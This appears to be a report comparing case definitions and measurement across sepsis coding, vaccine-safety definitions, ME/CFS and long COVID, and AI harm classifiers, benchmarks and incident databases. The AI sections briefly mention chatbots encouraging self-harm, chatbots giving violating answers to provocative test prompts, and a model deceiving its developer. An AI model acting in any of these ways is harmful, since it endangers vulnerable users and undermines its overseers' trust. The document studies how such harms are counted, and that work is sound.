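Among patients who met the rule, the share with a narrow sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%, an increase of about a fifth, which is too small to explain the whole gap. The rest probably comes from codes given to patients who did not meet the rule, which fits the researchers' view that hospitals were recognizing milder cases. Counting milder cases also made sepsis look less deadly. The hospital death rate fell by 7.0% a year among patients with narrow codes, but by only 3.3% a year among those who met the rule.

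The rule misses about 30% of sepsis cases, and about 30% of the stays it flags are not sepsis. Its total is very close to the true number partly by luck, because these errors nearly cancel out. The sensitivity estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from 53% to 92%. But for measuring a trend, constant errors matter more than small ones, and a fixed rule is less likely to drift than the habits of thousands of doctors and coders.

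Errors in the codes also vary between countries. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that sepsis rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 according to hospital records, while the narrow and broad codes showed falls of 4.0% and 2.9%. Adjusting the Hong Kong figures for the error found in the American study would have moved them further from the records. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019, compared with 1.0% by narrow codes and 1.4% by broad ones. Even the broad codes gave too few cases in that study, whereas in the American study they gave twice as many as the doctors found.

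### What a fixed rule still depends on

The main objection to the sepsis rule is that it can only use what doctors chose to test and treat. Lactate is the clearest example, because hospitals were ordering the test more and more often, so a rule that included it would find more cases even if patients were no sicker. Rhee and colleagues therefore decided in advance to leave lactate out of the trend. When they put it back, measured sepsis rose by 3.5% a year instead of 0.6%. Leaving lactate out made the years easier to compare, but it removed 23% of the cases in 2014, which made the rule worse for counting cases in a single year.

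A hospital that takes fewer blood cultures will also appear to have less sepsis. The program treated any missing laboratory result as normal, so ordering fewer laboratory tests could lower a hospital's count too. Accepting a culture from any part of the body would have raised the 2014 figure from 6.0% to 7.1%. Doctors checked records at only five hospitals, in Massachusetts and Georgia, so the error rates at the other 404 may have been different.

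Doctors also can't use the rule at the bedside, because they can't wait four days to see whether a patient is still on antibiotics. Some of the rule's apparent errors arise because it and the reviewers defined sepsis differently. Many false positives were patients whose doctors suspected an infection that the reviewers later ruled out. Counting suspected infection as sufficient and using the rule's definition of organ failure raises precision from 70% to 88%.

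### Case definitions that a computer can run

Rhee and colleagues had to write their program specifically for sepsis. The Open Syndrome Definition offers a common format for defining any disease. It stores each definition as a structured file containing its source, date, version and a set of criteria combined with AND, OR or AT LEAST.

*The Open Syndrome Definition* (Gomes Ferreira, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) includes two definitions of measles. The European one requires a fever, a maculopapular rash (flat and raised spots) and at least one of a cough, a runny nose or conjunctivitis. The Indian definition of a suspected case requires only the fever and rash, or a health worker who suspects measles. A child with a fever and rash but no other symptom is a suspected case in India but not a case in Europe. With both definitions in the same format, a program could apply them to one set of patients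 and count those classified differently, much as a bridging study does.

The format can also record "a health worker suspects measles" as a criterion, but a program can only check whether somebody wrote down the suspicion. Two clinics with identical patients but different note-taking would still get different counts.

The new format has had only modest testing so far. *The Open Syndrome Definition as a Machine-Readable Standard for Public Health* presents 40 definitions in the format, and software confirmed that the files have a valid structure. After reading the results, two of the paper's authors judged that language models could convert written definitions faithfully. A prototype lets users upload a table of patients and see who matches a definition. The researchers left quantitative testing for later, so it isn't yet clear how often the prototype and an epidemiologist would agree about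 the same patient.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Most harm definitions are hard to write this way, because no laboratory value or simple list of words can determine whether a post demeans someone. A policy-following classifier might be able to, since it can apply a definition written in ordinary language.

Most classifiers don't take the policy they enforce as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers usually collect thousands of examples labelled under a policy and train the classifier to imitate the labels, so they have to retrain it if the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content as separate inputs, writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies to the content, and then gives a decision.

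OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and got credit only if it was right about all of them. The larger version got 46.3% of items right, and the model it was built from got 32.5%. This scoring is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 46%. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than one that reasons from the policy.

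A later system, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler method. A small model receives a piece of content and a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and returns the probability of "yes". To make its answer depend on the question, the researchers trained it on harmful passages paired with two questions each, one about the harm the passage contained and one about a related harm that it didn't.

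Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3% on a separate list of harms with different categories from the training list. This was a little below the 94.1% of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which has nearly seven times as many parameters as Shieldstral. But language models wrote each test item to fit a single category, and the categories in real policies overlap. In one example, a text describes a kidnapping, and the expected answer to a question about deliberate physical harm is no, though many people would answer yes.

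### How well they follow unfamiliar policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* gives a harder test that uses images. It includes 16 policies from the same family as those used to train its own models, and 12 that it held out of training. The pair score in this table is roughly how often a model gets both policies in an opposing pair right.

| | F1, familiar policies | F1, held-out policies | Pair score, familiar | Pair score, held-out |
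|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| People | 89.1 | 91.1 | – | – |

The two PolicyShiftGuard models score 20 and 38 F1 points lower on the policies they were not trained on. Gemini, a general-purpose model, has a higher F1 than either of them on those policies. The larger PolicyShiftGuard is better than Gemini at changing its answer when the policy changes, which Llama Guard 4 almost never does. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for a guard model that checks the actions of AI agents. The model was right on 89.3% of the paper's own test and 71.8% of another benchmark, DynaBench. A developer's own test is therefore a poor guide to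 how a classifier will handle somebody else's policy.

The method *PolicyShiftGuard* uses to produce its reference labels resembles the sepsis rule more than its classifiers do. Three models first record facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A program then applies the policy to those facts. For example, a medical policy allows nudity in a medical setting, while a family policy blocks it. A platform that stored such facts could apply a new policy to old images without running another classifier, but only if it had already recorded the facts the policy used.

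For a test on real posts and a real platform's policy, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They call the collection ModerationBench. Members of the team labelled every post, then gave general-purpose models a policy of about 3,000 words and 177 rules. These are the results on 1,000 random posts, of which the annotators judged 2.7% harmful:

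| System | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models found far more of the harmful posts than Bluesky did, but they also flagged many harmless ones. The figures are rough because fewer than 30 of the posts were harmful. A sensitivity of 0.67, for example, could be anything from about 0.5 to 0.8. Bluesky may also have been following a somewhat different rule. It doesn't publish its moderators' detailed instructions, so the researchers had a language model draft some of the rules from other documents.

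Specialized safety models did worse. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own policy and 0.24 with Bluesky's, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Shieldstral scored 91.3% on its developers' test, but here it flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13. Its training on single questions may have made it poorly suited to such a long policy. Splitting the policy into separate questions might help, though that would need testing.

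### Relabelling stored content under one rule

Suppose two companies have stored their chatbots' responses and labelled them under different harm definitions. To compare the chatbots, they could relabel everything in four steps:

1. **Fix the text.** They agree on one policy, including its exceptions, and give it a version number.
2. **Fix the model.** They use one version of one classifier, with the same prompt, settings and threshold. A model with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is safer than an online service that the provider may change or withdraw.
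3. **Run it on every source.** Each company can do this on its own computers and publish only the totals, as the sepsis researchers' partners did.
4. **Check a sample from each source by hand.** People label some flagged and some unflagged responses from each chatbot under the same policy.

The last step matters because a classifier's error rates can differ between sources, as they did between languages. In this example it flags the same number of responses from both chatbots:

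| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful in a sample of 500 flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Harmful in a sample of 2,000 unflagged | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated harmful responses | 1,698 | 898 |

Chatbot 1 produces nearly twice as much harm, which the flags alone would not have shown. The estimates from the unflagged samples are the least certain. Two harmful responses in a sample of 2,000 could mean about 12 to 350 among the 98,000 unflagged responses, but chatbot 1 still produces more harm even at those extremes.

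Stored conversations can lack information, just as hospital records can lack a blood test. If one company keeps whole conversations and the other keeps only the last message, the same policy will flag different things. A reply that looks rude alone may be a joke between friends. The companies should therefore limit both sets to the information they have in common, even though the labels will be less accurate. Rhee and colleagues similarly left out lactate to get a fair trend.

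Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 applied the full policy to about 49 Bluesky posts per minute, with text and images, so a million would take two weeks on the same equipment. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for the 4,000 posts, or roughly $12,000 per million. A random sample would be much cheaper and is usually enough to estimate a rate. OpenAI saves money by using small, fast classifiers to select what goes to its reasoning model. This works better for blocking harm than for counting it, because any harm the small classifiers miss never reaches the reasoning model.

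### Two models, two readings of the same text

Models can apply the same written policy differently. Four models labeled the same random Bluesky posts under one policy. Dividing each model's sensitivity by its precision, as in the sepsis table, gives the ratio of its count to the annotators' count. Gemini 3.5 flagged about 1.2 times as many posts as the annotators did, Qwen3.5 1.4 times, Gemma 4 1.6 times and GPT-5.6 1.9 times. If one platform used Gemini and another used GPT, the second would seem to have about 50% more harm even if their content were identical.

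Using one model everywhere removes that gap, but the result still depends on the model chosen. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 have the same F1 on the random posts, yet they apply parts of the policy differently. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, their agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Gemma often labelled a post rude when Qwen labelled it safe. When the models were prompted for reasons, Gemma's explanations tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen's tended to cite its exceptions. A platform full of crude banter would therefore look worse under Gemma, and changing the model could change which of two platforms looks better.

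Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in every disagreement, but they agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.27. For some posts, the policy doesn't contain an answer. The companies can still run a second model on a sample from each source and publish both sets of results. If both models rank the chatbots in the same order, the choice of model probably doesn't matter much for that comparison. If the rankings differ, the companies can look at the posts behind the disagreement, add a rule that settles them, and rerun everything under the revised policy.

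## Vaccine safety and the Brighton Collaboration: common definitions and reporting

Researchers can apply one rule to old records only if hospitals or companies kept the records and let someone run the rule on them. Vaccine safety researchers often can't count on either. Serious reactions are so rare that researchers have to pool reports from many trials and countries, each with its own forms, doctors and laboratories. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network of volunteer experts launched in 2000, writes common case definitions to make those reports comparable.

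### Nine definitions of fever

Before then, researchers often couldn't compare two vaccines even on fever. Brighton volunteers who reviewed 120 vaccine safety studies found nine different minimum temperatures for a fever. In 102 studies they found 11 different minimum sizes for a reaction around the injection site.

Health departments had the same trouble with diseases. In 2003, Colorado reported 2,947 cases of West Nile illness, Nebraska 1,942 and neighboring Kansas 91. Colorado and Nebraska included illness with fever in their definitions, but Kansas did not.

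A group of 5 to 20 volunteers writes each Brighton definition by reviewing the literature, agreeing on a draft and asking other experts to comment on it. The Brighton Collaboration published the first six in 2004 and had written more than 80 by May 2024, according to the Global Vaccine Data Network's *Safety by Numbers, Issue 6, May 2024* (2024).

Hospitals differ in the tests they can run, so each definition has several levels of diagnostic certainty. The founders avoided the usual terms "definite", "probable" and "possible" because a reader could take "probable seizure" to mean a seizure that the vaccine probably caused. A Brighton level describes only how strong the evidence is that a seizure occurred.

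### Five levels for anaphylaxis

Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that develops quickly and can kill. Gold, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2023), in *Anaphylaxis*, revised the 2007 Brighton definition after its heavy use during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns. For levels 1 to 3, the signs must spread from one body system to another within an hour. The level then depends on which signs the report describes:

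| Level | What the report must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major skin sign and a major sign from another system | Hives on the chest, and a wheeze that a nurse hears |
| 2 | Major signs from two systems other than the skin | A wheeze that a nurse hears, and measured low blood pressure |
| 3 | One major sign, and a minor skin or respiratory sign from a different system | A wheeze that a nurse hears, and widespread redness without itching |
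| 4 | Too little information to decide | "Anaphylaxis, gave adrenaline", with no signs described |
| 5 | Enough information to conclude that it doesn't meet the definition | A brief faint with no other signs |

Unlike the sepsis rule, this definition doesn't count treatment as evidence, so a doctor who gives adrenaline readily won't produce more cases. It also isn't a guide to treatment, and doctors should give adrenaline whenever they suspect anaphylaxis, whatever level the report later gets.

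Barth, Weißer and colleagues (2023), in *Anaphylactic reactions after COVID-19 vaccination in Germany*, used the 2007 version to classify reports sent to Germany's vaccine regulator by March 2022. They placed 183 at level 1, 121 at level 2, 17 at level 3 and 241, or 43% of the total, at level 4. The regulator sent questionnaires to doctors whose reports lacked details, and published its rates both with and without level 4. Without level 4, there were 0.19 reports per 100,000 doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 0.07 per 100,000 doses of Moderna's, so the Pfizer-BioNTech rate was about 2.7 times Moderna's. Including level 4 raised the rates to 0.33 and 0.19 and reduced the ratio to about 1.7.

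People can still apply a common definition differently. Gold and colleagues describe 31 American reports that CDC reviewers had accepted as anaphylaxis under the 2007 definition. Allergists who reassessed them under the same definition accepted only 20. Fourteen qualified under a second set of criteria and 7 under a third. The problem was partly the wording, which let a swollen lip count as both a skin sign and a respiratory sign. The revised definition no longer allows this. It also leaves out symptoms that only the patient can feel, such as a tight throat, because anxiety can cause them too. Before finishing the revision, the working group's members separately classified 15 reports and used their disagreements to improve the text. Companies could test a draft harm policy in the same way.

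How researchers look for cases can affect the measured rate more than the definition does. A study that actively followed 64,900 vaccinated employees found 16 cases of anaphylaxis. Gold and colleagues convert this to 216 cases per million doses under the Brighton definition and 140 under a stricter American one. CDC's estimates, based on voluntary reports, were 2.5 to 4.7 per million. Sixteen cases give only a rough rate, but that imprecision can't explain a difference this large.

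A case's level depends on the hospital as well as the patient. *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings* (Sintayehu, Shaum and colleagues, 2024) applied the definitions to 203 suspected cases of various conditions at Ethiopia's largest referral hospital. It placed 187 at levels 1 to 3, 7 at level 4 and 9 at level 5. But none of the 11 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, reached level 1, because that level requires a spinal fluid test and only one of the patients had a result. A study that counted only level 1 cases would have found no Guillain–Barré syndrome at the hospital.

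Under this system, hospitals diagnose and treat patients in their own ways but also report cases in a shared minimum form. Poorly documented cases get a lower level of certainty instead of being dropped. An AI company could likewise enforce its own policy and also report its results under a common definition. It would need a label for conversations that lack the context to judge. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label marks items near the model's dividing line between safe and unsafe, however much context they contain, so it doesn't serve this purpose.

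### AILuminate: one test for every chatbot

MLCommons has tried to create a common standard for chatbots with AILuminate, a safety test that uses the same harm definition for every product. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. Testers send a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories. Four cover violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, and the sexual exploitation of children. The others are hate, defamation, sexual content, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, privacy violations, intellectual property violations, and specialized advice on elections, finance, health or law. A group of language models then judges whether each answer violates a written standard, and people check a small share of the judgements.

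MLCommons converts the share of violating answers into a grade, mostly by comparison with a reference system:

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers |
| Very good | Less than 0.5 times as many as the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the reference models have fewer than 15 billion parameters. If MLCommons replaced them with safer models, an unchanged chatbot could fall from "good" to "fair", so grades from different versions of the test may not be comparable.

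Comparing every chatbot with the same reference doesn't remove the judges' errors. Suppose 1% of the reference system's answers and 0.4% of a new chatbot's truly violate the standard, which should earn the new chatbot a grade of "very good". If the judges catch every violation but also wrongly flag 1% of acceptable answers, they will report violation rates of about 2.0% and 1.4%. The new chatbot's rate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 times the reference's, and its grade drops to "good". A chatbot that never violated the standard would miss "excellent" if the judges wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of its answers. MLCommons warns users about noise from automatic evaluation.

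MLCommons' AILuminate test launched in December 2024 with grades for more than 13 systems, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that supports AI testing tools, helped develop the test and is leading work on a Chinese version. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that developers get no advance access to the official prompts or the judging models, which makes it harder to train a chatbot for the test. Other researchers have adopted parts of the standard without using the test. For example, SalamahBench uses MLCommons' categories, and CourtGuard uses some of its rules.

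Critics worry that a good grade could give false reassurance. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists ways in which benchmarks can mislead their users, starting with problems that the developers of AILuminate's predecessor found in their own test. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on solving these for version 1.0, but they found many more. Version 1.0 evaluates only one prompt and one answer at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over a long conversation. It leaves out bias for a similar reason. Because the prompts are deliberately provocative, a violation rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of ordinary answers are harmful.

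### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets platforms keep their own content rules but requires them to report their moderation in a common format. The European Commission adopted the reporting templates in November 2024. Platforms had to start collecting the data in July 2025, and the first harmonized reports were due in early 2026.

The templates have shared categories such as illegal or harmful speech, scams and fraud, self-harm, and the protection of minors. Each platform has to fit its own rules into these categories, in effect making its own crosswalk. Two platforms with the same number of removals for harmful speech may therefore have removed different kinds of posts.

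The Act also requires platforms that use automated moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language, which should help expose gaps like the one Sabadin and colleagues found between English and Arabic.

But the Act doesn't define "error rate", and reasonable definitions can give very different results. When only 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless items can be wrong in 98% of its flags, and a platform could call either figure its error rate. It could also use the share of removals that users successfully appealed, but that would leave out every mistake nobody challenged.

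*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) places platform transparency reports in its strongest class of evidence, along with vehicle crash filings. That seems fair for counts of removed posts. For error rates, it depends on whether the platform explains which numerator and denominator it used.

### What counts as an AI incident

Several organizations collect reports of AI systems causing harm in the world, mostly from the news. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare their definitions with those in recent laws:

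| Source | What counts | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Yes |
| AIAAIC, a public repository | A sudden public event, such as a disruption, loss or crisis, that causes harm | Yes, if it could have caused harm |
| OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No |
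| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Much the same harms, but most must be serious | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Catastrophic harm, or death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and a pharmacist stops the user from taking it. The event fits the AI Incident Database's definition but not those of the OECD, the EU or California.

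Incident databases also need a rule for what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with Americans who sought support. Using a language model, they found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But two of the 2025 entries each summarized many cases, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The OECD's incident monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and summaries, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

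The researchers then estimated true totals from surveys, user numbers and OpenAI's published figures about ChatGPT. By their estimate, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. They classify the problem as "mitigating", with medium confidence, because the risk per conversation fell even though total harm grew.

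That fall depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgement of which answers were undesirable, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. When they allowed for uncertainty, the probability of "mitigating" was only 59%. Their method has a useful counterpart to Brighton's level 4. They record a figure as unclassifiable if nobody can estimate it even roughly, instead of treating missing data as an absence of harm.

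A rate also needs a suitable denominator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, suggests three for AI in hospitals: model outputs, clinical decisions made with AI help, or patient visits in which an AI system was active. If 10 patients came to harm in a month with a million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 5,000 visits, the rate would be 0.001%, 0.02% or 0.2%.

### Self-driving cars in the news and in official filings

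Self-driving cars are a rare case in which news-based incident counts can be checked against better records. Companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days and disclose the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with the AI Incident Database.

They borrowed the idea of phases from the monitoring of epidemics. Their six phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and each is supposed to suggest a different response from governments. They used the same rules to assign a phase to each month, once from the news and once from the filings, for 85 months. (The dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.)

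The phases matched in 15.3% of the months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, so kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

The phases could not match in 46 of the months, because the database had no incidents and the rules therefore assigned "no evidenced occurrence", a phase the filings never received. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, a little more than the 8 or so matches expected by chance. That level of agreement is far too weak to guide a regulator.

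The two sources also count different events. California requires a filing even for minor collisions, which may never reach the news, while the database includes a few incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The low kappa therefore reflects differences in definition and coverage as well as poor reporting.

The mileage data help distinguish how dangerous the driving is from how much of it there is. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents reported in the news stayed roughly flat while companies drove more miles, so incidents per million miles fell, although the decline was not statistically significant.

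Abraham and colleagues argue that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. They could identify two turning points for the risk by reading the news reports themselves: when the company Cruise expanded in California and when it stopped. But they were already studying the official filings, so this wasn't a blind test. In a fair test, experts who hadn't seen the filings would read the news reports.

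### A reporting form for harm classifiers

A common form for harm classifiers could let developers keep their own policies while giving readers enough information to compare the results. Brighton's levels would need some adapting. With three annotators for each response, they could be:

- **Level 1:** the annotators see the whole conversation, and all three judge the response harmful
- **Level 2:** they see the whole conversation, and two judge it harmful
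- **Level 3:** they see only part of the conversation, and at least two judge it harmful
- **Level 4:** they have too little context to decide
- **Level 5:** they have enough context, and at least two judge it harmless

The form below has example entries for an imaginary classifier. The developer would also store the policy version and the criteria met for each label, as a platform should when it changes its policy.

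| Field | Example entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | Policy 4, full text attached; counts dangerous advice even if nobody follows it | Incident databases disagree about near misses |
| Results by shared category | Counts for the 12 AILuminate hazards, with other harms listed separately | AILuminate tests every chatbot on the same hazards |
| Unit judged | One response, read with the conversation before it | AILuminate misses harm that builds up over several turns |
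| How items were found | 10,000 responses, drawn at random | Active searches found far more anaphylaxis than voluntary reports did |
| Total traffic | 2 million responses in May | Without the miles driven, crash counts can't separate danger from use |
| Labels at levels 1 to 5 | 60, 30, 20, 140 and 9,750 | Dropping level 4 would have removed 43% of the German reports |
| Flags at levels 1 to 5 | 57, 24, 12, 40 and 49 | The Digital Services Act doesn't define "error rate", but readers can calculate any version from counts |
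| Agreement between annotators | A second team relabelled 500 responses; kappa 0.70 | Allergists accepted only 20 of the 31 cases that CDC reviewers had accepted |
| Results by language | The same counts for English and Spanish | The Act requires accuracy by language from the largest platforms |
| Access to test items | The developer had not seen them | AILuminate keeps its official prompts secret |

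Readers can use the counts to see how much the uncertain responses matter. In this example, the classifier would have its highest F1, 74%, if the developer dropped the 140 uncertain responses at level 4. Its sensitivity would then be 85% and its precision 65%. Counting those responses as harmless would lower F1 to 64%, and counting them as harmful would lower it to 62%.

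## Chronic fatigue syndrome and long COVID: competing definitions with no test to settle them

The Brighton levels rank cases by the strength of the evidence, and a better test can move a case up. A spinal fluid test, for instance, might have raised some of the Ethiopian patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome to level 1. Chronic fatigue syndrome and long COVID have no such test. Chronic fatigue syndrome, which many researchers now call ME/CFS (ME stands for myalgic encephalomyelitis), leaves people exhausted for months or years, often with pain, poor sleep and a relapse after exertion. Long COVID means symptoms that persist after a coronavirus infection. Doctors diagnose both mainly from what patients tell them and by ruling out other diseases, so when two definitions classify a patient differently, no laboratory result can show which is right.

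### Two surveys that used the same definition

Most research on chronic fatigue syndrome has used a definition from 1994. It is looser than an earlier CDC definition, which *EBV Chronic Infections* reproduces:

| | Earlier CDC definition | 1994 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | New, lasting six months | Lasting or recurring for six months, not relieved by rest |
| Activity | Cut to less than half | Substantially reduced |
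| Other symptoms | 8 of 11, or 6 with two physical signs, such as swollen lymph nodes | 4 of 8 |
| Other explanations | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Some later definitions are narrower than the 1994 one. *Prevalence of myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) in three regions of England* applied three definitions to a population of 143,000 and found a prevalence of 0.19% under the 1994 definition, 0.11% under a Canadian one and 0.03% under a third. *A comparison of health status in patients meeting alternative definitions* found that among Australians who reported having the illness, 91% met the 1994 definition, 60% also met the Canadian one, and 49% met both of these and a set of international criteria.

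The CDC got an even larger difference without changing the definition at all. *Prevalence and incidence of chronic fatigue syndrome in Wichita, Kansas* (2003) estimated that 0.24% of adults had the illness, with a 95% interval of 0.14% to 0.33%. Four years later, Reeves, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Prevalence of chronic fatigue syndrome in metropolitan, urban, and rural Georgia*, put the figure at 2.54%, almost eleven times as high. Both surveys used the 1994 definition, but they applied it differently:

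| | Wichita | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Question to each household | Is anyone fatigued? | Does anyone have fatigue, pain, poor sleep, memory problems or another listed symptom? |
| Severe fatigue | Direct questions | At least 13 for general fatigue or 10 for reduced activity, on scales from 4 to 20 |
| Reduced activity | Direct questions | A score in the lowest quarter of the population on any of four scales |
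| Other symptoms | Four of eight | Four of eight, with a minimum score for frequency and severity |

Reeves and colleagues calculated that asking only about fatigue would have missed 13 of their 113 cases, or 11.5%. That figure counts each clinic case equally, although some represented many more people than others. The clinic examined 292 of the 469 people who had met the definition over the phone and had no other explanation for their illness, and found 84 cases. It examined only 268 of the 1,763 people who were chronically unwell but had not met the definition over the phone, and found 26. Scaling these results up to the full groups gives about 135 cases in the first and 171 in the second. This rough calculation omits the survey's other weights, but it suggests that more than half of the estimated cases came from people whose phone answers had not fitted the definition, so the choice of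 whom to examine may have mattered as much as the questionnaires.

CDC researchers also compared the two methods on the same people, which is a form of double coding. Reeves, Wagner and colleagues (2005), in *Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, did so when they introduced the questionnaire method, and Unger, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Methods of applying the 1994 case definition of chronic fatigue syndrome*, repeated the comparison in Georgia. The last three rows of this table follow from the counts:

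| | Wichita participants | Georgia participants |
|---|---|---|
| People classified both ways | 164 | 499 |
| Cases by direct questions | 16 | 59 |
| Cases by questionnaires | 43 | 71 |
| Cases by both | 10 | 44 |
| Ratio of questionnaire cases to direct-question cases | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Overlap | 20% | 51% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The results differ partly because the direct questions also changed. The 2005 study required fatigue to interfere with activities "a lot", while in Georgia a yes to any of three questions about limits on work, education or leisure was enough. Both ratios are far too small to account for an elevenfold gap. Unger and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both which definition they used and how they applied it.

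### Did the questionnaires count people with depression?

Critics thought the questionnaire method misclassified people with depression as having chronic fatigue syndrome. A depressed person could easily agree with "I get little done", one of the items on the reduced activity scale. Jason, Evans and colleagues (2011), in *Fatigue Scales and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, tried the method on 27 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 37 with major depression. Every patient with the syndrome met the fatigue cutoffs, but so did 92% of those with depression. With all the criteria applied, 14 of the 37 depressed people (38%) still counted as cases. (The paper also gives a specificity of 0.51, which would mean 18 of the 37.) The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it largely through support groups and online advertisements.

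White (2007), in *How common is chronic fatigue syndrome*, added that people counted as fatigued if their fatigue was at least as bad as the median for well people, which would include at least half of the healthy population. The median probably came from sick and well participants together, which would make the cutoff stricter than White believed. In the 2005 study, the least ill group averaged 8.7 for general fatigue, far below the cutoff of 13. White also cited a British survey in which prevalence fell from 2.6% to 0.5% when researchers excluded people with a psychiatric disorder, though some of those excluded may have become depressed because they were ill.

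Unger and colleagues defended the method with their Georgia data. Doctors and psychiatric interviewers had already removed 249 of 751 people because their symptoms might have another cause. Of the 86 people either method then classified as cases, only one had moderate to severe depression, and both methods included that person. People found only by the questionnaires also had worse fatigue and more severe symptoms than people found only by direct questions, but this is weaker evidence because they had to score badly on those same questionnaires to be selected. They also reported more bodily pain, which the method didn't use to select them.

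Both sides may be right, since they tested different things. The questionnaires included many depressed people when researchers used them alone, but few in Georgia after the interviews. The CDC's procedure excluded only some kinds of depression, such as the melancholic subtype, and other definitions have different exclusions. In 2015 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, proposed criteria that rule out very few other illnesses. Jason, Sunnquist and colleagues (2015), in *Unintended Consequences of not Specifying Exclusionary Illnesses for Systemic Exertion Intolerance Disease*, found that these criteria included many people with major depression and raised a community prevalence estimate of 0.42% to about 2.8 times that figure. A more accurate questionnaire can't settle whether a person can have both chronic fatigue syndrome and depression, because that depends partly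 on what chronic fatigue syndrome is.

### Five definitions of long COVID on the same patients

Published estimates of long COVID vary even more widely. Wisk, L'Hommedieu and colleagues (2025), in *Variability in Long COVID Definitions and Validation of Published Prevalence Rates*, took definitions from five large studies, whose own estimates for the first five months after infection ran from 2.6% to 47.4%. They applied all five to American adults who had had COVID-like symptoms and taken a test:

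| | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence at 3 months, lowest to highest | 30.8% to 42.0% | 28.1% to 40.3% |
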